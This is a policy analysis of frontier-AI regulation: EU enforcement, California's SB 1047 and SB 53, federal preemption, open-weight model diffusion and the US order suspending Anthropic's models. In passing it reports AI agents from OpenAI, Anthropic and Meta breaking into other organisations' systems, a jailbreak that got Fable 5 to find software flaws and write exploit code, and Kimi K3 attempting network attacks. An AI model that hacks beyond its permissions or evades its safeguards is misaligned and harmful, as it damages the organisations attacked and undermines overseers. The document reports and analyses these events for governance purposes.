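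A developer could also comply with an order by withdrawing its model from Europe and continuing to sell it everywhere else. The Commission would then have enforced its rule without changing how anyone builds frontier models. How often this happens depends on what the European market is worth to the developer compared with the cost of the order. A withdrawal would be evidence that the EU can govern its own market, while a worldwide change to the model would be evidence that it can also influence how frontier models are built.

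A second postponement would be a simpler test of whether lawmakers are willing to apply the high-risk rules. Those rules now have fixed dates, and the standards bodies have until December 2027 to finish. If lawmakers postpone the rules again even though the standards are ready, the official explanation for the first delay will be much less convincing.

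## California's frontier-model bills and the fight over state laws

The European Commission can order a model off the market, although it has not yet done so. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state's attorney general seek similar orders from a court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. California's choices matter beyond the state because it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

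### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The table compares the texts that lawmakers passed. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training costs; also some expensive fine-tuned versions | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
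| Companies covered | Developers of those models, and data centres whose customers could train one | Developers of those models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harms in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | In place before training starts, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | A published framework, which the developer must follow |
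| Release | Forbidden if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | No requirement; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
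| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees who work on these risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the safety plan, the incident reports and some protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the attorney general's express power to seek a court order, which were the provisions that could have stopped a model. A large developer breaks the law if it departs from its published safety plan, but it writes the plan itself and can loosen it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

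SB 53 also has smaller penalties than SB 1047. Every model covered by SB 1047 would have cost over $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first serious violation would usually have been above $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million must publish basic information and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

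Both bills use the same compute threshold, which is ten times the EU's. A training run of that size would cost a developer as efficient as DeepSeek about $169 million. If the price of computing fell by about 40%, such a model would drop below SB 1047's cost test, but SB 53 would still cover it. Neither bill would have covered the Chinese models of 2026 for which estimates exist. Even Kimi K3, which is probably just above the EU's threshold, is far below California's. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

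### The arguments over SB 1047

Supporters presented SB 1047 as modest. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the requirements as having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. This describes the safety plan fairly but leaves out the ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk. A developer would have had to judge whether a model's risk met that standard, knowing that a court might later disagree and award damages.

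Linklaters' *A delicate balance* reports that OpenAI argued the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Leaving the state might not have helped a company avoid the bill, which defined developers by what they trained and did not mention where they were based. The worry about innovation is more reasonable, because a cautious company might have held back a harmless model to avoid a lawsuit.

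Opponents also spoke up for people who would never train such a model. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Few small entrepreneurs or academics spend $100 million on a training run, so the bill would have affected them mainly through the open-weight models they build on. Developers would have had to take reasonable care over many modified copies of their models as well as the originals. Some might have stopped releasing weights to avoid being responsible for other people's changes.

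Newsom made three main objections in his veto message. The bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, even when the setting was not risky. Finally, he thought the bill was not based on evidence about where AI was heading.

The first two objections also apply to SB 53. It uses the same compute threshold, adds a revenue test that excludes more companies, and does not distinguish between risky and harmless settings. Newsom signed it anyway. The evidence had improved by then, because outside experts he enlisted after the veto had produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. But the clearest difference between the two bills is how much they require of developers,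 and that probably explains his change of mind better than model size does.

### Whether the veto shows that frontier AI cannot be regulated

The rest of Newsom's veto message counts against that claim. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a California-only approach might well be justified. Legislators had also passed the bill comfortably, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom alone blocked it, and the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the number needed to override him.

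The veto is almost no evidence about capacity, because nobody got to enforce the bill. On will, a veto had perhaps a 50% chance under both the pessimistic and the conditional verdicts, since limits on releases should fail if either is right, and perhaps a 35% chance under the optimistic verdict. It therefore favours pessimism over optimism by a factor of 1.4 and doesn't help decide between pessimism and the conditional verdict. Readers who see the veto as a quarrel over drafting could put the factor at 1. Others may think that optimists should have expected a governor who agreed about the danger to sign, in which case the 35% might be 20% and the factor 2.5, though even then the evidence would be weak.

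### The first year of SB 53

After lobbying by the technology industry, lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it, Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept confidential developers' assessments of models they use internally. They also limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

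That last change soon mattered, because state officials said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover break-ins by Anthropic and Meta models that were disclosed later.

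Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 1047 would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, because its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably raised that risk. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because its ban on unreasonable risk did not apply to models that a developer was only testing, although its general duty of care did.

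Compliance with SB 53 is hard to judge from outside. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but its text acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The existence of those frameworks therefore doesn't show that the law works, though the law may have made some of them more complete. In February 2026 the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) still had no official reporting system and was giving developers a contact address instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It has since opened an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

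Developers' filings there are confidential. The office will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, so nobody outside the government yet knows how many incidents developers have reported, if any. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and no suit seems to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of a public suit could mean that developers are complying or that nobody has checked.

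Employees could reveal a breach, but Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments left too few of them protected. An engineer who does not work on safety risks, for example, has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for stronger rules later. Its contributors include people who now work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. They concede that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack without the law's help, which supports their point.

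### Laws that followed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its list of what an incident report must contain, as quoted by the insurance and risk publisher IRMI, matches SB 53's almost word for word. The state's attorney general enforces the Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which California had dropped along with SB 1047.

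California returned to outside checks in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 began as a plan for a register of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills.

OpenAI reversed its position on state rules a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, when it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious break-ins. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also hinted that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025, saying that federal rules would be better but that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Washington had acted. Both companies also have a commercial reason to support mandatory checks. They already let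 a federal agency test their models voluntarily, so a legal duty would add relatively little to their burden and would bind competitors who do less.

New York and Illinois largely followed California's model, so these laws are not independent successes. SB 53 had perhaps a 70% chance of passing under the conditional verdict, 60% under the optimistic one and 40% under the pessimistic one. Its passage therefore favours the conditional verdict over the pessimistic one by a factor of 1.75. The later laws might add a factor of 1.2, mainly because Illinois restored audits, for a total of 2.1. A pessimist who always expected low-cost disclosure rules to pass could raise the 40% to 60% and give the later laws no weight, leaving about 1.2. Lowering the 40% to 25% and keeping the factor for the later laws would give 3.4. As with the veto, the score concerns political will, since no state has yet made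 a large developer do something it strongly resisted.

### Attempts to override the states

The federal government could still preempt these state laws, meaning override them with a federal rule on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI*, 2026). The vote is weak evidence of support for frontier-model laws, because the ban would have covered state AI laws in general and a senator could oppose it because of deepfakes or children's safety. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission, thinks broad preemption can no longer pass but preemption limited to safety testing could. Frontier-model laws may therefore be the state AI laws most at risk.

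A second attempt in Congress also failed, and by March 2026 Republicans were planning a third, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that five months later the task force existed, but the Commerce Department had not finished its list of those laws.

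The pressure may have worked in Colorado, whose 2024 law covered high-risk uses of AI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". California, New York and Illinois have kept their frontier-model laws.

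Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have come to include more federal regulation in return. A draft bill of June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July the two proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would block new state duties only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main things that the state frontier laws regulate.

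The federal bill is in some ways stronger than the laws it would displace. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes annual audits for large developers and an emergency authority for the government. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) classifies any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as one. Preemption by a law like this would replace weaker limits with stronger ones, so pessimists could not count it as support for their view.

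Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new majority can block preemption but can't easily pass its own version. It lacks the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto (Jones Walker, *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"*, 2026). The executive order and the task force also remain.

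The two sides have not moved much closer since the election. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the head of an industry association says companies need one set of requirements in all fifty states, because inconsistent rules burden small firms most. The Utah Republican Doug Fiefia replies that states should be free to respond to new risks, and that a three-year freeze is "a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and those risks are most of what the frontier laws address.

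The frontier laws survived two failed attempts in Congress to override them and a year of executive pressure. That outcome had perhaps a 60% chance under either the optimistic or the conditional verdict and 40% under the pessimistic one, a ratio of 1.5 against pessimism. Someone impressed by Colorado's retreat, or by how little the surviving laws require, could raise the pessimistic figure to 60%, which would make the laws' survival no evidence either way. A reader who thinks pessimists were confident of a federal override might lower it to 25%, for a ratio of 2.4. This score overlaps with the one for the later laws, because governors who expected Washington to override those laws would have had less reason to sign them.

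### Whether only easy rules pass

A sceptic can accept every one of these events and still argue that they show only that easy rules pass. The two California bills support this argument. Lawmakers first passed a ban on dangerous releases, which the governor vetoed. They then passed a disclosure law after cutting its penalties by 90%, and the companies it regulates had already been doing most of what it requires.

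Illinois's audits are the best reply to this objection, because an auditor can find that a company has broken its own rules. But the audits are not due to start until 2028, and legislators can easily move such a date, as the EU has shown. The objection is also close to what we would expect if the conditional verdict is right, so it weakens the optimistic view more than any other.

A state law that delayed or changed a release its developer wanted would settle much of the argument. SB 53 might do this indirectly if a company held a model back because releasing it would breach the company's published framework. Outsiders could more easily recognise the effect of an attorney general's lawsuit or a critical audit in Illinois. A company's own statement that it delayed a model for this reason would not be enough evidence, because developers also postpone models for commercial reasons and may prefer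 to cite safety.

Suppose the chance of a documented case by the end of 2028 is 30% under the optimistic verdict, 15% under the conditional one and 5% under the pessimistic one. Seeing a case would then favour optimism over pessimism by a factor of 6, while not seeing one would favour pessimism by a factor of less than 1.4. It would be stronger evidence against optimism if a developer knowingly broke its framework, paid the $1 million penalty and released the model anyway. For a model that cost $169 million to train, the penalty would add about 0.6% to that cost.

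## The spread of open-weight models

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety plan, and the European Commission can order a model off the European market, but neither can recall weights a developer has already published. The important questions are therefore whether governments can prevent the most dangerous releases and whether a delay of a few months helps.

### What a developer gives up

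A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban customers, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Other people can often undo the model's safety training, as they could with Llama 2.

Further training can also add abilities. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, says in its model card *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvements came from later training. Its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled, and the company says this ability "developed faster than we expected". A safety test before release covers only the developer's finished model, and someone else with enough chips and skill may make it more dangerous afterwards.

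Open weights also have advantages. UK AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no supplier can change or discontinue. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open models as a hedge for countries without a frontier developer, because the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the US government could cut off foreign users within days.

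### From Llama to Qwen, Kimi and GLM

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, most of the well-known open-weight models came from the United States, with a few from France and the United Arab Emirates. Woodward and Rogoyski write that American companies such as Meta pioneered open release and that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it.

Open-weight models have improved a great deal. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the French Mistral 7B scored 111 in September 2023, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 had scored 126 in March 2023. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi said that its new MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open models on a different index, by Artificial Analysis, with 46.3 points. GLM-5.3 had 45 and Kimi K3 had 44.

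American companies still publish weights, but usually not those of their best models. OpenAI released the open gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch scores them at 141 and 150, respectively. Meta keeps its Muse Spark model closed, but the Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that it had released the weights of a related model, Muse Glimmer. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. It also says the leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

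It is harder to establish how many people use open models. Download counts are a poor guide because one person may download a model many times, while another may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* reports that open models handled 54% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects software developers to many models, on 25 August 2026. This figure covers one day on one platform, and a Chinese state newspaper chose it. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey in which nearly half of the start-up founders who replied used open models in their products, but the survey comes from a letter against restrictions. Both figures probably overstate the use of open models, but they would be hard to explain if few people used such models.

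### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Using the same method, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

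This method is generous to open models. Epoch treats an open model as having caught up if it does better in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the benchmark data. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored above GPT-5, which was eight months older, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that developers of closed models do not always release their best models. The true gap is therefore probably wider than four months.

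UK AISI tested only hacking, and it says its results do not support conclusions about other abilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute is less confident in the network result because it has fewer such simulations.

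| Who measured | What they measured | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

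The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its research on the subject. The estimates don't show a clear trend. The overall lag seems to have grown by a month and the hacking lag to have shrunk, but these changes are small compared with the differences between methods. All the estimates are between three and ten months, much less than the "couple of years" Toner had in mind for a capability to reach a laptop.

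### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested an open model together shortly before its developer planned to publish the weights. Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available online on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American institute.)

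In one test, models attacked the simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step is better evidence of the gap than the number of completions.

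In the other test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for intermediate stages. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

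The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to find out what the models could do, so the comparison overstates how much help ordinary customers get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access.

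TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. The assessment had given both governments a few days' notice of what the model could do, but neither had authority over a developer in Beijing, so they could only warn people. The model's results were well below the frontier, so it was not the most dangerous model in existence, but its failure to refuse offensive tasks did not prevent its release.

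### What a lag of L months buys

Suppose that a closed developer reaches a dangerous capability and the government keeps the model from the public. An open-weight developer reaches the same capability L months later and holds back its weights for a further D months. If there are several such developers, the public has to wait for

the smallest value of L + D among them

If open-weight developers release every model they build, restricting a closed model delays wide access to its capabilities by at most the time open-weight models take to match it. If that lag is six months, an order that comes two months after the closed model goes on sale can keep the capability from the public for at most four months.

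The formula also shows why one cautious developer makes little difference. If the leading open developer never releases its weights and a rival is two months behind, the public waits two months longer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. That delay adds about 8% to a six-month lag. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

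Restricting access to a closed model may lengthen the lag before open models match it, because open developers can't distil the model without access. It could also increase demand for open alternatives. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Whether defenders can use the time

Hardware gives defenders some additional time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, they fill 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

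2,800 / 80 = 35 H100s

Few criminals own enough chips to run the largest open-weight models. But GLM-5.3, the open model that scores highest on Epoch's hacking index, has only 320 billion weights and would fit on four H100s. Renting four would cost $8 an hour at the $2 rate that DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip. The American chip rule of November 2026 would not prevent this, since it lets a Chinese company use about 758 H100s in one data centre without a licence. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Scarce hardware therefore limits how many copies of a model people can run more than it limits who can run one.

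Open models may soon fall further behind the frontier. Fraza, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a Reuters report of 26 November, says that new limits on renting chips may push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027, and that Moonshot's big releases could come a year apart instead of six months. A developer's lag grows until its next release. If it trails by L months on release day and releases a model every T months, while the frontier advances steadily, its average lag is L + T/2. Doubling T from six months to twelve would add three months to the average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before. If this happens, chip controls will have slowed open releases that no government could stop directly. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, though not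 on weights that are already public.

Defenders can use the same open-weight models as attackers. According to the Atlantic Council, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open model after closed models refused to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated because extortion gangs can change tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can.

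Epoch's research of October 2026 supports the critic. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Software companies have always taken time to deliver a fix after writing it, and AI makes this delay more dangerous. Six months is long enough to update a browser but probably too short to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

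### American and European choices

The US government has chosen not to restrict open weights, so their spread is weak evidence about whether it could stop American developers from publishing them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the risks because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models.

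The EU AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones. A developer that publishes its model under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, three strong open models from around the start of 2026, each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about half the amount above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk.

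American officials began to reconsider their approach to open-weight models in the summer of 2026, mainly over Chinese models. The Atlantic Council reports that they considered measures that could have amounted to a ban, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others objected in a letter of 24 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which compete with their own models on price. The White House reportedly preferred to ban particular models.

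*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the US government was relying on measures such as bans on government purchases, and had not responded to allegations of large-scale distillation by putting Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. In Congress, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Even a ban on American use would not have stopped people in other countries from downloading the models.

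A Senate proposal would do more to restrict American releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators want the federal government to be able to block a model it considers unsafe. If this power covered open-weight models, officials could block a release before the weights were published, when doing so would still have an effect. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models does not cover open ones.

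### China's draft controls

The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so Beijing's policy matters more. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The draft would restrict exports of the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the draft would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

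It is unclear whether this would stop open releases. The draft excludes technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. GLM-5.3 has less than a sixth of the two trillion weights in the size test, so the draft would cover it only if it ranked in the top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the government had finalized the rules. The categories that require registration include licensing a technology abroad, but it is uncertain whether publishing weights for everyone counts as licensing.

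Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. They connect these decisions with the draft. The timing fits, but two months before the draft appeared, Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3, and according to Epoch's data, Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025. Alibaba may simply want customers to pay for its best model.

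Removing an ability before release is a compromise, since the developer still gets the users and goodwill that open weights bring. Li Xiaojian of the safety company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removal makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate the risk. GLM-5.3 is a reason for caution, because its hacking ability came from training that Z.ai added to an older base.

### Scoring the evidence

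The lag slightly supports the conditional verdict, but it was already counted in the score for efficient Chinese models. Nobody can recall published weights, but everyone predicted this, so it favours no verdict. The ratio for the capacity to prevent a release is close to 1, because no government is known to have tried to stop one of its own developers from publishing a leading model.

These events are more informative about whether governments are willing to act. Until the autumn of 2026, governments let developers publish increasingly capable models, including one that government testers had found would attempt attacks. China then proposed controls with lighter requirements for open-source models, and some developers limited their releases slightly. I would give this history a probability of 0.45 under the conditional verdict, 0.4 under the pessimistic one and 0.25 under the optimistic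 one. It favours pessimism over optimism by a factor of 1.6 and hardly distinguishes pessimism from the conditional verdict. An optimist could fairly argue that no open model has yet been dangerous enough to justify a ban, and raise the optimistic figure to 0.4, which brings the ratio down to 1. Someone who thinks the hacking results already justified action might lower it to 0.15, which raises the ratio to 2.7, but even that is weak evidence.

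UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next test is how long open models take to match their hacking ability. UK AISI warns that its estimates of the lag between open and closed models don't predict this. If no open model has caught up with them by April 2027, the lag in hacking will have grown to at least a year, and pessimists will find it harder to argue that open models follow too closely for a delay to help.

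Far stronger evidence would come from a developer that finished such a model, showed independent testers what it could do, and then kept the weights private for a year for safety reasons while its rivals did the same with theirs. The rivals matter because the public gets access as soon as any one developer releases such a model. If the chance of this joint delay by the end of 2028 is 40% under the optimistic verdict, 15% under the conditional one and 5% under the pessimistic one, seeing it would favour the optimistic verdict over the pessimistic one by a factor of 8. China could bring about the delay by refusing licences. If Beijing instead automatically approved a model that its own testers considered dangerous, that would be evidence about whether governments are willing to control these models. A leak of weights that a government had forbidden anyone to publish would be evidence about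 whether governments are able to control them, and optimists would find it much harder to explain.

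## Government orders and company pauses on closed frontier models

A developer can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch one of its closed models off. Over the next few months, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their own work after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### The order to Anthropic

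Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order's licence requirement extended to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

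The stated reason for the export controls was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). But the immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail to block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak and used it to make Fable 5 find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one of them.

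Anthropic says other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do all of this too. If so, Chinese intelligence officers could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government had not published the order or its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the case.

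Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets his department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department regularly sends companies private letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, a position it abandoned again in its November rule on rented chips.

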